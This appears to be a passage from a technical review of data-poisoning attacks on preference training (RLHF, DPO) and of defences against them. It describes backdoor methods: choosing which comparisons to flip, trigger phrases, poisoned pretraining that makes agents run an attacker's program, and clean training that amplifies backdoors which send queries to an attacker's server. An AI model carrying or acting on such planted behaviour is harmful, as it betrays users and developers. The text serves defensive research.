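The attacker first trains a clean policy with DPO and calculates how much higher its implied reward is for the winning answer than for the losing answer in each comparison. The attacker then poisons the comparisons with the largest differences. After Llama 2 7B was trained for five passes over the data, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of its answers to triggered prompts on a scale from 1 to 5.

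| Poisoning rate | Random choice | Largest leads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.5% (212 comparisons) | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 1% | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 4% | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 4.3 |

By this measure, 212 chosen comparisons did as much harm as about 1,700 random ones. By a clean reward model's scores, they did slightly less harm than the 1,700 random ones. The number of passes also mattered. After only two passes, GPT-4 rated the model with 212 chosen comparisons at 2.1, almost the same as the model with 212 random ones.

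The table is good evidence that choosing comparisons carefully helps the attacker, but weaker evidence that DPO is easier to poison than PPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues did not run PPO themselves. They took the 4% figure for PPO from Rando and Tramèr, who mostly chose comparisons at random. With randomly chosen comparisons, DPO also needed about 4%. Pathmanathan and colleagues note, however, that choosing comparisons with large reward gaps had not made the PPO attack more efficient. That may be a real difference between the methods, but the two studies also differ in how they trained and tested their models.

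The attacker also has to know which model the developer will train. The comparisons with the largest leads for Llama 2 were almost entirely different from those for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. Even Mistral and Gemma shared only 22% of their top 0.5%.

Without a trigger, the attack needed far more data. In Mistral, flipping a selected 25% of the labels had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random. A lower β also made the backdoor stronger, because it let the policy move further from the starting model. Lowering β therefore seems to help the attacker, even though it reduces the influence of each flipped label.

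### Differences between models

In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) compared 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained using DPO. They tested eight scenarios, all with the trigger "What do you think?" at the end of the prompt. In four, the trigger was meant to make the model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration, and the attacker altered 3% of HH-RLHF. In the other four, it was meant to make answers less helpful, truthful, honest or faithful to the user's instructions, and the attacker altered 5% of UltraFeedback.

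The trigger's effect varied widely between models. Averaged over the four subjects, it raised the share of answers mentioning the subject by 82 percentage points in Qwen-1.5-14B but by only 0.7 points in Yi-1.5-9B. Larger models were not consistently safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average rise was 8 points in the model with 0.5 billion parameters, 78 in the one with 14 billion and 54 in the one with 32 billion. In Llama 2, it fell from 67 points with 7 billion parameters to 12 with 13 billion.

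In the other four scenarios, clean models scored about 40 to 65 for helpfulness, and poisoned models scored 21 to 58 points lower when the trigger was present. Honesty scores never fell by more than 12 points. Without the trigger, most models behaved almost normally in all eight scenarios.

The choice of trigger may explain some of the differences between models. "What do you think?" raised Llama-3-8B's mentions of Tesla by only 6 points, but "SUDO" raised them by 97. Honest prompts probably contain "What do you think?" fairly often, so honest comparisons may weaken its link to Tesla, which can't happen with "SUDO". Fu and colleagues tried other triggers on only two models, so their ranking of the models may partly reflect how readily each one links an ordinary phrase to unusual behaviour.

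They also varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a log-linear formula to the results. For Microsoft's Phi-2 and mentions of Tesla, it is

log f = 93.94 · r − 7.22

where f is the share of answers that mention Tesla and r is the poisoning rate. Each extra percentage point of poisoned data multiplies f by e^0.94, or about 2.6.

Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially change a model. For Phi-2, however, their formula predicts that going from no poisoned data to 0.1% would multiply the mentions by only 1.1. The fits are also unreliable for some models. At a poisoning rate of 3%, the formula for Phi-2 predicts 1.2%, close to the measured 1.3%. But the formula for Llama-3-8B and Trump predicts an impossible 189%, and the one for Qwen-1.5-14B and Tesla predicts 6.5%, far below the roughly 65% measured in the main experiment.

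Fu and colleagues also planted the four subjects through supervised tuning. Mentions rose by an average of 4 points under DPO and 86 under supervised tuning in Phi-2, 43 and 95 in Llama-3-8B, and 82 and 97 in Qwen-1.5-14B. The poison had much less effect through preferences, at least in Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B.

Switching from DPO to a similar method made less difference. In a separate test on Llama 2 7B, the average damage was 30 points with DPO and 23 to 29 with four alternatives. The lowest figure came from IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the winner and the loser. Fu and colleagues suggest IPO did better because it is less prone than DPO to overfitting, or learning its training examples too closely.

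### Preferences that rarely show in the answers

In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested how completely a model acts on the false preferences it has learned. They mainly studied poisoned data that also raises a model's benchmark scores, which gives developers a reason to use it. With supervised tuning, their backdoors worked on at least 82% of new triggered inputs in every setting.

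They then tried DPO on HH-RLHF with 10% of the pairs poisoned. The trigger was any prompt about AI. In each poisoned pair, the preferred response expressed a negative view of AI, and the rejected response gave similar information without that view.

| | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training pairs where the winner was more probable, before DPO | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| The same, after DPO | 98.7% | 99.6% |
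| New answers with a negative view of AI, before DPO | 1% | 1% |
| The same, after DPO | 30% | 7% |

One possible reason is that DPO trains the model to widen the gap between two answers, which doesn't necessarily make the preferred answer likely. Suppose the model starts out giving the negative answer a probability of one in a billion and the neutral answer one in a hundred million. If training lowers only the neutral answer's probability, to one in ten billion, the negative answer becomes ten times as likely as the neutral one, but the model will almost never write either.

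The experiment can't show how much of the difference this explains. The researchers measured the preference on training pairs and the behaviour on new prompts, so the models may also have failed to apply what they learned to the new prompts. They ran the test only once for each model. Even so, a low rate of visible misbehaviour could let such data go unnoticed, especially as Qwen's helpfulness score rose by 18 points after the same training.

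PPO and best-of-N reward answers the policy itself writes, which may be why small errors in the reward model grew so much in the work of Wang and Baumgärtner. But the studies used different models, data and goals, so their figures can't be used to rank the training methods fairly.

### What theory proves about RLHF and DPO

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) calculate how many comparisons an attacker must inject for training to end close to a chosen target policy. They assume the attacker knows the honest data and the starting model, and can write pairs of answers with any difference in features. They also assume linear rewards and log-linear policies, so the results don't apply directly to large networks.

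For RLHF on single answers, they prove that the attacker never needs more than about

(λ · W² + 2 · N · W) / 0.28

comparisons. N is the number of honest comparisons, W is the overall size of the reward weights that lead to the target policy (the square root of the sum of their squares), and λ is the strength of a term that keeps those weights small.

For DPO, they prove that the attacker always needs at least about

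λ · (D − s)² / 0.28 − N

comparisons. D is the distance between the weights of the starting policy and those of the target, s is an allowance for how close the attacker needs to get, and λ is now the strength of a term that keeps the policy near its starting point.

Nika and colleagues combine the two results to compare the methods. As the attacker's target moves further from the starting model, the minimum number of poisoned preference samples needed against DPO rises relative to the number that would be enough against RLHF. They conclude that DPO tends more strongly to stay near the starting model under attack.

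This guarantee is weak in practice. If λ is 1, D is 10 and s is close to zero, an attacker facing no honest data needs about 360 comparisons. With 1,000 honest comparisons, the formula gives a negative number, so it sets no minimum. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the result is meaningful only for a small dataset or a distant target. The proof also depends on the extra term with strength λ, so it guarantees no minimum for the original DPO loss, which lacks that term.

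The theory therefore doesn't contradict the successful DPO attacks. It also doesn't show which method is safer for a developer with tens of thousands of honest comparisons.

### Backdoors from other stages of training

Clean preference data may not repair a model that is already poisoned. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They designed the poisoned text to make a model working as a computer assistant download and run an attacker's program when it saw a file path containing a certain company's name. They then applied supervised tuning on clean data, DPO on clean safety comparisons, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check.

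The backdoor survived in the largest model, which had 32 attempts at each triggered prompt. The model produced the harmful command at least once on 92.0% of these prompts after supervised tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Counting one success in 32 attempts is generous to the attack, although an attacker may need only one. The honest safety comparisons probably contained nothing about such file paths, which would explain why DPO barely changed the behaviour. After all the training, the figure for the smallest model was only 13%, so the larger model's size seems to have helped the attacker here.

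Clean training can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) used poisoned supervised tuning to teach Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to send questions to an attacker's server. Before reinforcement learning, the models did so at most 0.2% of the time. After reinforcement learning on clean data, they did so on 40% to 98% of prompts like those in training and on 13% to 30% of new ones. The server returned correct answers, so asking it earned more reward than working alone.

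When Lai and colleagues started with a weaker backdoor, created by poisoning 2% of the supervised data, the same reinforcement learning did not amplify it. As with best-of-N, the model had to produce the planted behaviour occasionally before training could reward it. The training used checkable tasks instead of human preferences, so moving away from preference data doesn't remove the danger.

### Does the attacker need a share of the data or a fixed number?

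Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple backdoor in a model during pretraining, regardless of how much clean text was in the training data. It is unclear whether a fixed number of poisoned preference comparisons would also be enough, regardless of how many clean comparisons there are.

Most of the preference experiments can't show whether the damage depends on the poisoning rate or on the number of false comparisons. Wang, Pathmanathan, Fu and their colleagues all varied the rate within datasets of fixed size, so the number rose with it. In HH-RLHF, one percentage point is about 1,600 comparisons, and the log-linear formula from *POISONBENCH* would fit equally well with the number in place of the rate.

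*Best-of-Venom* hints that the number of poisoned comparisons matters more than their share of the dataset. The poisoning rate was more than four times as high in HH-RLHF as in Stanford Human Preferences, but the poisoned reward models favoured the planted answers over the original winners about equally often, 88% and 90% of the time on average. However, the attacker injected more comparisons into Stanford Human Preferences, the larger dataset, and also had an easier task there, because a clean reward model already favoured the planted answers 65% of the time, compared with 22% on HH-RLHF.

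The formula from Nika and colleagues for RLHF gives an upper limit on the number of poisoned comparisons an attack needs. This limit grows with the amount of honest data, which seems to support the opposite view, but a particular attack may need far fewer comparisons than the limit.

Whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the comparisons or only a fixed number probably depends, as it does for label flips, on how much of the honest data bears on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants longer answers should need roughly a fixed share, while a fixed number might be enough to make the reward model respond to a secret trigger. The multiple-choice results in *LLM Hypnosis* fit this pattern, since the number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share.

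Even if an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, that number may be large. When Hu and colleagues used a rare string as the trigger and poisoned 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues used, the finished model produced the harmful command on 1.4% of prompts. With about 500,000 poisoned documents, it did so on 20%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the near-constant number applies to simpler behaviour, such as writing gibberish. They kept the total amount of text the same, so their results don't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the text made the difference.

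A direct test would keep the same false comparisons, add more and more honest ones, and measure the damage to both the reward model and the finished chatbot. The results could differ because the chatbot may pick up the damage during PPO only if the trigger also appears in a certain share of the prompts.

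## Which spam-era defences work on preference data?

In published tests, no spam-era defence has reliably stopped an attacker who chooses which preference comparisons to falsify. Some defences reduce the damage, but they usually also worsen models trained on honest data. Others appear to have no published test on preference data. The best way to judge those is by whether preference data meets their assumptions.

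### Measuring the effect of each comparison

Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) judges a training message by its effect on a small spam filter. A preference version would train two reward models, one with a suspect comparison and one without it, and test both on trusted comparisons. This would probably fail.

One comparison has too little effect on a reward model to measure. In *Aligning to Illusions*, even swapping 10% of the labels at random barely changed a reward model's accuracy. RONI avoided this problem with spam by testing messages on filters trained on only 20 or 100 messages, but a reward model trained on 100 comparisons would have learned very little about good answers. A developer could instead test all of one annotator's comparisons together, which would take 70 extra training runs for a dataset with 70 annotators.

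Even a large effect can be invisible in the trusted data. Suppose a linear reward model has a feature that equals 1 for a harmful answer to a prompt with the trigger, and 0 otherwise. If the trusted comparisons never include the trigger, this feature is always 0 in them, so its weight can take any value without changing their scores. The attacks that Wu and colleagues used to promote a single answer are also hard to detect this way, because they barely reduce accuracy on held-out comparisons.

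Impact testing should work better against an attack that makes the reward model worse in general, or one whose goal the developer has guessed. For example, a developer who suspected an attack meant to lengthen answers could check how often the reward model prefers the longer of two answers.

### Adjusting the thresholds

Dynamic thresholds move a spam filter's cut-offs when an attack raises the scores of spam and ham together. Such a shift isn't a problem for a reward model, because only the differences between rewards matter.

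False comparisons cause harm by changing the differences between answers' scores. If a bad answer scores 2 and a good one scores 1, no cut-off will rank the good answer higher.

Rescaling the rewards does affect PPO, but halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The policy then learns less from both the false comparisons and the honest ones.

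### Annotators' records and majority votes

Reputation schemes for webmail users rely on the provider's eventual verdict on each message, but preference data seldom comes with such a verdict. Wu and colleagues point out that even manual checks could not reliably identify false labels, because a strange label may be an honest but unusual opinion.

The nearest substitute is other people's judgement of the same two answers. Wu and colleagues recommend having many annotators each label a small share of the data, and deciding each comparison by a majority vote of several annotators. They tested neither measure, but simple arithmetic shows how much voting might help.

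Suppose 4 out of 70 annotators always vote for the worse answer, and the developer assigns comparisons at random. Suppose also that honest annotators pick the wrong answer 2% of the time, as they might with obvious spam. The attackers then add 5.6 percentage points to the share of wrong labels if each comparison gets one label, but only 1.3 points if the developer takes a majority vote of three annotators.

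Honest annotators disagree much more about chatbot answers. If every comparison were equally hard, the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors would mean that each picked the less popular answer about 16% of the time. At that rate, the attackers add 4.8 points with single labels and 4.3 with a majority of three. Voting corrects many honest mistakes, but it hardly reduces the attackers' influence, because the two honest voters often disagree and the dishonest one then decides the result.

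Reputation scores should catch an annotator who lies constantly, but not one who lies only on a few targeted comparisons. If 70 annotators shared 30,000 comparisons equally, each would label about 430. Lying on two of them would lower an annotator's rate of agreement with others by less than half a percentage point, while chance would typically move it by about two. The developer could mix in test questions with obvious answers, but a careful attacker would answer those honestly.

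### Removing unusual comparisons

Other defences look for suspicious training examples regardless of who supplied them. Wu and colleagues tested two such filters against their attacks. Spectral anomaly detection flags examples whose internal representations differ from the rest in a consistent direction. The loss filter trains a reward model, removes the comparisons that the model fits worst, and trains a new model on the rest. This filter had an advantage because it was set using the true size of the attack, removing 1.5 times as many comparisons as the attacker had flipped.

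They also tested ALIBI, which keeps all the data but adds random noise to the labels so that no single label has much influence. It then uses the known amount of noise to estimate the original labels.

| Task | Spectral detection | Loss filter | ALIBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness of chatbot answers, 0.3% flipped | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Simulated robots | Little effect in most cases | Little effect in most cases | Helped in Hopper and Walker2D, but not in Reacher |
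| Atari games | Generally ineffective | Limited effect, usually close to ALIBI's | Limited effect, but the most consistent |
| Amazon reviews | Little effect | Little effect | With 10% flipped, cut promotion from 100% to about 60% and demotion to about 40% |

The attack on the chatbot data stayed nearly 100% effective against all three defences. The researchers left a fourth defence, Meta-Sift, out of this test because it requires repeated training, which was impractical for a language model. ALIBI did best on the Amazon reviews, but the attacker still succeeded more often than not at promoting a product. The attacks on the robots also remained fairly successful against every defence when 10% of the labels were flipped.

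Spectral detection probably fails on flipped comparisons because the prompt is ordinary and both answers are genuine. Only the ranking is wrong, and that is hard to distinguish from honest disagreement because many honest labels also go against the majority.

The loss filter can even help the attacker. In the earlier example, thirteen flips turned a 27 to 3 lead for answer A into a 16 to 14 lead for answer B. A reward model that fits those votes has a loss of about 0.63 on each vote for B and 0.76 on each vote for A, so a filter that removed the 14 worst-fitting votes on the topic would delete all the remaining votes for A, which are honest. If the attacker had flipped only 11 labels, A would still lead by 16 to 14, and the same filter would delete all the false votes along with three honest ones. The filter therefore works in this example only if A still leads after the flips.

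This may be what happened with the chatbot data, where the attacker flipped many near-copies of the same comparison. Relabelling by nearest neighbours would probably fail here too, because the flipped copies would be one another's neighbours, like the messages in a spam campaign.

### Shorter answers but more harmful ones

Wang and colleagues tested a loss filter against RankPoison, an attack they designed to make a chatbot's answers longer. They removed the 5% of comparisons with the highest loss and repeated the training.

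| | No attack | RankPoison | RankPoison with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers longer than the clean chatbot's | – | 73.1% | 65.3% |
| Average length, in tokens | 63 | 86 | 77 |
| Reward model scores the safer answer higher | 69.9% | 69.0% | 69.9% |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 9.9% | 12.0% |

Filtering out high-loss comparisons undid about 40% of the extra length that RankPoison added to the chatbot's answers, but made the chatbot more likely to give harmful ones. RankPoison flips comparisons that were nearly ties, so the flipped comparisons need not have a high loss. The filter may therefore have removed many unpoisoned comparisons that were hard for the reward model to fit, including some that trained it on safety.

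Testing the reward model would again have missed this, because its accuracy on safety returned to the level of the clean model.

### Looking for planted answers

Baumgärtner and colleagues say the false comparisons in *Best-of-Venom* are difficult to detect, and call poisonous data detection ineffective against this kind of attack. They did not run a detector. They based these claims on how closely the planted answers resembled the originals in meaning and wording, which was to be expected because the planted answers were rewrites of good ones.

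One of their own measurements points the other way, with planted answers differing from winning answers more than honest losing answers did. It compares how often each token appears in two sets of answers and is 0 when the sets match. In HH-RLHF, the difference from winning answers was 0.15 for losing answers and 0.27 for planted ones. In Stanford Human Preferences, the figures were 0.11 and 0.32.

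Counting names might also have exposed the attack. Every planted comparison mentioned the target, so an attack that praised Coca Cola would put that name in more than 4% of the comparisons in the poisoned HH-RLHF data. Brand names are normally very rare there. Starbucks, for example, appears only 38 times in the winning answers of the full training set of 160,800 comparisons. Counting names would work less well if the target were a common subject, or if the attacker promoted an opinion without using a fixed name.

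### Separate data for the reward model

*Best-of-Venom* offers more encouraging evidence for another defence, which is to train the reward model and tune the policy on data from different sources. SpamAssassin has a similar safeguard, since it uses hand-written rules to label its training mail.

Baumgärtner and colleagues simulated this with the test described earlier. A clean reward model rarely selected a poisoned policy's planted answers until most of the answers contained the target.

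The test did not include retraining the policy on the clean model's choices, so it measures only what happens at each selection. Repeated training on those choices might gradually remove the planted opinion, because the clean reward model would keep choosing other answers.

The defence also has to work when the attacker poisons the reward model's data and leaves the tuning data clean. Baumgärtner and colleagues think that attack would probably fail unless the clean policy already mentioned the target often. With one exception, their attacks succeeded only when the reward model preferred the planted answer over the original winner at least 82.8% of the time. That threshold may not hold for other models or training methods.

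Using separate data would not protect a developer if both sources contained the same public dataset, or if an attacker could submit data to both. This defence also does not apply to DPO, which has no separate reward model to keep clean.

Using a smaller reward model, in the hope that it would not learn from a small number of false comparisons, did not work reliably. The smaller model was harder to turn against a target in HH-RLHF, but in Stanford Human Preferences it favoured the planted answers about as often as the larger one.

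### Checking labels against safety features

*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) scores each comparison by how well its label fits the content of the two answers. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features have recognisable meanings, such as refusing a harmful request.

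The researchers trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety comparisons, and looked for features that were much more active in winning answers than in losing ones, or the reverse. GPT-4o rated how relevant the strongest features were to safety, and the researchers kept 32. To score a comparison, they subtracted the strength of the unsafe features from that of the safe ones in each answer, adjusted both results for length, and then subtracted the losing answer's result from the winning answer's.

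A comparison scores low when the less safe answer seems to have been preferred. When Shi and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 4%, the smaller reward model's safety score on RewardBench rose from 92.3 to 94.2, and the larger one's from 94.9 to 96.5. Removing a random 4% gave 93.0 and 94.3 respectively. Removing more than the lowest-scoring 4% gave smaller gains, possibly because it discarded rare but useful examples.

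These tests used ordinary data, so they show that the method can remove unhelpful labels but not that it can stop an attack. An attacker could also use the same scores to choose which labels to flip. When Shi and colleagues flipped the highest-scoring 0.5% of comparisons, about 500, the smaller model's safety score fell to 83.1. When they flipped the top 5%, it fell to 71.8, while the model's score on general chat did not fall. Flipping 5% at random left the safety score at 92.8.

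The defence might catch this attack, because swapping the answers reverses the sign of the score. The comparisons the attacker chose for their high scores would become the lowest-scoring in the dataset, so the defender would remove them first. The false comparisons behind a jailbreak backdoor should also score low, since a harmful answer wins each of them. Both predictions assume that the poisoned reward model still has recognisable safety features. RankPoison should be much harder to catch, because it flips comparisons where the two answers are about equally safe. An attacker who wants to promote a brand would have no reason to touch the safety features.

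### Training methods for honest mistakes

Several versions of DPO tolerate wrong labels without trying to find them. One of them, rDPO, assumes that each label has the same chance ε of being wrong. If z is the lead that the policy's implied rewards give the recorded winner, and ℓ(z) is the ordinary DPO loss, the corrected loss is

[(1 − ε) · ℓ(z) − ε · ℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε)

On average, the corrected loss equals the loss that the correct labels would have given. Random flips shrink majorities, and the correction in effect restores them to their original size.

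That stretching is harmful when the flips are not random. With ε at 30%, the correction treats an observed majority of 53% as a true majority of 58%, so it would enlarge answer B's false lead of 16 to 14. When the observed majority is over 70%, the implied true majority is over 100%, and the loss on that topic, taken alone, pushes the two answers apart without limit.

Yang and colleagues tested rDPO and other methods on 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, using a log-linear policy with fixed features. In each attack, 30% of the labels were false, which the researchers call a severe stress test, not an estimate of what happens in practice.

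The table shows how far each trained policy is from one trained with ordinary DPO on clean data. The distance is the KL divergence across 100 candidate answers per prompt, which is 0 when two policies give those answers the same probabilities. The highest-impact attack flips the comparisons that can affect training most. The targeted attack chooses flips that push the policy in the opposite direction from honest training.

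| Training method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-impact attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| DR-DPO | About 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

rDPO removed three quarters of the damage from random flips. But when the attack was targeted, it left the policy almost four times as far from the clean policy as ordinary DPO did, even though the researchers had given it the true share of false labels.

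DR-DPO gives less weight to comparisons with a high loss. Like the loss filter, it is weak if the policy has already learned the false labels. WDPO and KLDPO were designed for training data that differs from the data the model receives in use. They resisted the targeted attack best, but they were about as far from the clean policy without an attack as with one. WDPO's loss includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which limits what the policy can learn from any labels, true or false.

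Tests on a full language model also give little reason to trust rDPO against chosen flips. In the earlier backdoor test on Llama 2 7B, which included four alternatives to DPO, rDPO lowered the average damage only from 30.0 points to 28.6. On helpfulness alone, it did slightly worse than DPO.

### Trim-K

Yang and colleagues designed Trim-K specifically for chosen flips. It relies on the fixed effect that each flip has on the gradient when DPO trains a log-linear policy. The size of that effect is the comparison's possible impact:

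s = β · (length of the difference between the two answers' features)

A comparison's score s is the same whether or not somebody has already flipped its label. In Trim-K, the defender chooses K, an upper limit on the number of false labels, then removes the K comparisons with the largest s and trains on the rest. This removes the comparisons that would be most useful to an attacker, without trying to work out which labels are false.

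The guarantee limits how far the average gradient can be from its value on the full, clean dataset:

deviation ≤ (K · δ + S) / N + K · δ / (N − K)

N is the number of comparisons, S is the sum of the K largest impacts, and δ is the largest impact left after trimming. The first part accounts for the honest evidence the defender threw away, and the second for the flips that survive trimming. If training stays within a bounded region, this also limits how far the finished policy can be from the clean one, however long training lasts.

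Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons and K is 100. The 100 largest impacts are all 0.2, and the rest are at most 0.05. Without a defence, 100 flips can change the average gradient by up to 0.0020. Trim-K reduces the effect of the surviving flips to 0.0005, but the allowance for discarded evidence adds 0.0025, so the total is 0.0030, which is larger than with no defence.

The same holds beyond this example, because the undefended limit is S/N and the Trim-K formula always adds two more terms to it. The formula alone therefore gives no reason to prefer Trim-K. In practice, the discarded comparisons may contain much the same evidence as the remaining ones, in which case trimming does less harm than the formula allows for. Yang and colleagues say that the guarantee does not rank methods or predict which will do best against a particular attack.

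They also tested Soft-Trim-K, which gives the riskiest comparisons less weight instead of removing them, and versions with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The results below come from the same tests as the previous table.

| Training method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-impact attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
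| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Penalty alone | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

The zero distances reported for Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K without an attack are for a defender who knows there is no attack and sets K to 0. When the defender instead expected 48,000 false labels in clean data, Trim-K's policy was 0.018 from the clean policy and Soft-Trim-K's was 0.007.

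Trim-K did very well against the highest-impact attack because the attacker had flipped exactly the comparisons it removes. Against the targeted attack, it did worse than no defence. It removed only 42% of the flipped comparisons and discarded nearly 28,000 honest ones. The flips it removed accounted for 59% of the attack's total impact, but that did not make up for the loss of honest comparisons.

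Combining trimming with the penalty kept the policy much closer to the clean one, but most of the improvement came from the penalty. Under the targeted attack, the penalty alone reduced the distance from the clean policy from 0.289 to 0.130, and trimming reduced it further to 0.118. To test whether the choice of comparisons mattered, the researchers compared Trim-K with removing the same number of comparisons at random, both with the penalty. Trim-K did better against both chosen attacks, while random removal did better against random flips and on clean data.

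The defence was not worth using against smaller attacks, which are more relevant to a developer. In separate tests with 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets, the targeted attack flipped between 5% and 30% of the labels. At 20% and 30%, Trim-K with the penalty kept the policy closer to the clean one than ordinary DPO did. At 5%, it left the policy at least twice as far from the clean one as ordinary DPO did in all three datasets. Most of the attacks on chatbots used rates of 5% or less.

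The defender also has to choose K. Yang and colleagues fixed the attack at 20% of the labels and chose K by comparing each policy with the clean policy, which a real defender would not have. For Trim-K without the penalty, removing nothing worked best in eight of nine runs.

In a preliminary test with a very small neural network as the policy, the pattern was similar. With 30% of the labels flipped, the distance was 0.213 with ordinary DPO, 0.297 with Trim-K, 0.141 with the penalty alone and 0.115 with Trim-K and the penalty together. The impacts change during training in such a network, and recalculating them every 500 steps reduced the distance for the combination from 0.115 to 0.106. None of these tests measured whether a chatbot gave better or safer answers.

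### Guarantees and consensus

Randomized smoothing, the certified defence against label flips, could in principle work on preference data too, because a comparison is a two-class example whose features are the difference between the two answers and whose label records which one won. With a linear reward model on fixed features, the method could guarantee that the model's choice between two particular answers would not change if an attacker flipped up to r labels.

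In the largest image test, the guarantee held for half the images with up to 0.35% of the labels flipped. Wu and colleagues needed 0.3% for their strongest attack, so a similar guarantee on preference data might just cover it. But it would not cover prompts with a trigger or other injected comparisons. It would also apply to only one choice at a time, whereas PPO responds to the size of thousands of rewards.

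Consensus among several reward models might protect against more kinds of attack. Shi and colleagues cite COBRA, a 2025 framework by Haider and colleagues that uses a consensus-based reward to limit the effect of malicious feedback. A simple version would divide the annotators into groups, train a reward model on each group's comparisons, and let the models vote on which answer is better.

Each dishonest annotator could then corrupt only one model, and each corrupted model could change the lead in the vote by at most two. The verdict is therefore safe from r dishonest annotators if the lead is more than 2r. With 11 models and one dishonest annotator, a vote of 7 to 4 is safe; with four, the vote would have to be at least 10 to 1.

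This guarantee would hold whatever the dishonest annotators did, including adding a trigger to their prompts, because the other models would not have trained on the trigger. But each model would learn from only a fraction of the data, and even models trained on clean data would often disagree about close comparisons. The guarantee would also fail against someone who could tamper with the whole dataset, such as its publisher.

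### The defences compared

| Defence | What it assumes | Result on spam or other classifiers | Result on preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| RONI | Trusted data reveals the damage | Caught every dictionary email, but at most a quarter of focused attack emails | Apparently untested; should miss triggers and targeted attacks |
| Dynamic thresholds | The attack shifts all scores but keeps their order | Protected ham, but marked almost all spam as unsure | Does not apply, because false comparisons change the order |
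| Reputation and majority votes | There is a standard of truth, or honest people mostly agree | Weak against stolen accounts with good records | Proposed but untested; honest disagreement should weaken it |
| Relabelling by neighbours | True labels surround the false ones | Restored normal accuracy on a small email dataset | Apparently untested; should fail when the attacker flips near-copies |
| Outlier and loss filters | False labels look unusual or fit badly | An attacker can choose flips that a classifier fits easily | No significant effect on the chatbot attack at 0.3%; against RankPoison, shorter but more harmful answers |
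| Separate data sources | The attacker can't poison both | SpamAssassin labels training mail with separate rules | A clean reward model chose few planted answers in early rounds; no test with retraining |
| SAFER | False labels conflict with known safety features | No direct equivalent | Improved reward models on ordinary data; untested against planted flips |
| Noise-robust training | Wrong labels are random | An SVM built for noisy labels resisted random flips but not chosen ones | rDPO did best on random flips, but worse than no defence on chosen ones |
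| Trim-K | The attacker flips the comparisons with the most impact | No direct equivalent | Very effective when this is true; worse than no defence against a targeted attack unless combined with a penalty |
| Certified smoothing | The attacker changes only a limited number of labels | Worked on images, with some loss of accuracy | Apparently untested; could cover single choices by a linear reward model |
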